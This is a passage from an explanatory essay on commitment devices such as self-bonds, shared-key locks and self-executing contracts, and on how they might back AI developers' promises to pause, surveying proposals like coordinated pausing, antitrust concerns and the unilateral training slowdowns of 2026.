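The law also allowed an exception called self-bonding, in which a company with healthy accounts could guarantee its own obligations. Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that they had held about $2 billion in self-bonds at the time. Wyoming had accepted $411 million of these from Alpha, and during the bankruptcy it settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million. Regulators avoided the worst outcome because most of the mines kept operating and their owners later replaced the self-bonds with insurers' guarantees. But a self-bond loses value as the company's finances worsen, which is when the regulator is most likely to need it. An AI company's safety promise has the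 same weakness if the company backs it only with its reputation.

A bond that held AI developers to a pause might have to be enormous. If breaking the pause would bring a company $50 billion and the company had an even chance of being caught, the bond would have to be at least $100 billion to deter it. Developers might also argue for months about whether one of them had broken the pause, whereas inspectors can see whether a mining company has restored a hillside.

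### Keys that several people hold

A lock with several keyholders prevents any of them from acting alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret key among several people. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then tells the first person the height after one step (10), the second the height after two (13) and the third the height after three (16). Any two of these points determine the line, and following it back to the start gives 7. One point isn't enough, because any number of lines pass through it. To require three people, the organiser would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

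ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key for the internet's naming system with a physical version of this idea. Each of its two sites has seven outside volunteers who hold keys or cards, and at least three of them normally have to attend before staff can use the master key. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these sessions. Two months later the pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling, and the system kept working because several of them trusted ICANN's staff, whom the lock was supposed to restrain, enough to send them their keys.

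The keyholders also have to be independent in practice. In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for an online game. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys, and the game's developer held four. Another keyholder had once let the developer sign on its behalf and never revoked the permission, so the thieves got all five signatures by breaking into one company.

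Chips that run only with a renewable licence would be a lock on AI training itself, and two governments could each hold a key.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

A lock can also operate by rule, with nobody deciding anything at the time. On a blockchain, a record that thousands of computers keep in common, people can store a program that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. Such a program could run the five firms' bond:

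1. Each firm sends its deposit to the program.
2. If fewer than five deposits arrive by the deadline, the program returns them all.
3. If all five arrive, the program keeps them for a year.
4. If an evaluator reports a breach, the program pays the offender's deposit to a charity. Otherwise it returns the deposits at the end of the year.

No firm can get an exception from the program, but the program can't observe a safety test, so the fourth step relies on the evaluator, whom a firm could bribe, deceive or shut out. The program would also act on a false report. In November 2020 the price of dai, a digital coin meant to be worth $1, briefly jumped to about $1.30 on one exchange, and Compound, an automatic lending system, used that price to value its loans. Borrowers who owed dai appeared to owe too much, and other users could seize about $89 million of their collateral under the system's rules.

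Programmers also cannot foresee every case. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. A flaw in the code let someone withdraw the same money repeatedly and take about a third of the fund. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to rewrite the shared record and return the money. That was arguably fair, but it showed that enough participants acting together can override a contract that none of them could break alone.

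If all the members of a pact come to regret it, they may agree to undo it. For example, five firms that found their pause too expensive could agree to return each other's deposits, even if the public objected. It would be safer to give one of the keys needed to release the deposits to someone who would be worse off if the pact ended.

Legislatures can release themselves from their commitments even more easily. In 2011 Congress set up automatic spending cuts meant to be unpleasant enough to force the two parties to agree on a budget. The parties failed to agree, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then loosened the spending limits four times before they expired in 2021. Owners can also release a company from its commitments. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a restructuring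 in October 2025, when the cap was making it harder to raise money.

### Which commitments have AI developers made?

Developers have adopted promises that depend on what their own models can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls these if-then commitments. Such a promise can leave a careful company restraining itself alone, which is why some companies added clauses about their competitors. Promises that depend on what rivals do have mostly remained proposals:

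| Commitment | What would trigger it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | A capability of the company's own model | Adopted, but companies can rewrite them |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises to stop competing with a careful rival and help it | The rival is close to building human-level AI first | Adopted, never used |
| Anthropic's June statement on a pause | Other leading developers verifiably pause | An expectation, not a binding promise |
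| Coordinated pausing | Any member's model fails a danger test | Not adopted |
| Staff pledge to stop work | Enough employees sign at every leading developer | Not adopted |
| Common limit on pretraining loss | A model reaches the limit | Not adopted |

The fullest proposal is *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers, once told, would pause related work. They would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. A developer that found a danger would therefore lose less ground to its rivals. But a company that was behind might welcome a false alarm that stopped the leaders, and a leader would have a stronger reason to avoid failing a test.

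Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the legal risk changes with how binding the scheme is. If each company decides for itself, antitrust law is hardly a problem, but nothing holds the companies to a pause. If they sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it as a limit on output without considering its benefits. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. But the notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause believable are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

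In its June essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead quotes the company as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but Anthropic's own statement settled none of these. OpenAI argued the same week that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

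Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) recounts how Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. None of the four offered a conditional pledge with a published threshold, which would have been a good answer because the first signatory would have lost nothing if the others refused. Six companies did sign the White House Accord on 29 September, but its four layers of control don't include a promise to slow down if the others do. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicted that the companies would find it difficult to agree.

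The slowdowns so far have been unilateral. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies lost time against their rivals, but the executives who ordered the delays could end them at any time. No frontier developer has announced a bond behind its safety promises, or given an outsider a key that it needs to train a model. Embedded evaluators could at least report whether a company had paused, and any conditional agreement would need that information.

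Employees could make a conditional pledge without their employers. Under a May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, they would promise to leave work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading developer signed. The proposal suggests first asking staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge. Colleagues would notice if a signatory kept working, so cheating would be harder to hide than a company's secret training run. But a low *N* would barely slow a large company, and a high one might never be reached. If even one developer had too few signatures, nobody elsewhere would be bound. Support for the July petition, which has 1,386 signatures according to its own website, was very uneven between companies even though it asked nobody to stop working.
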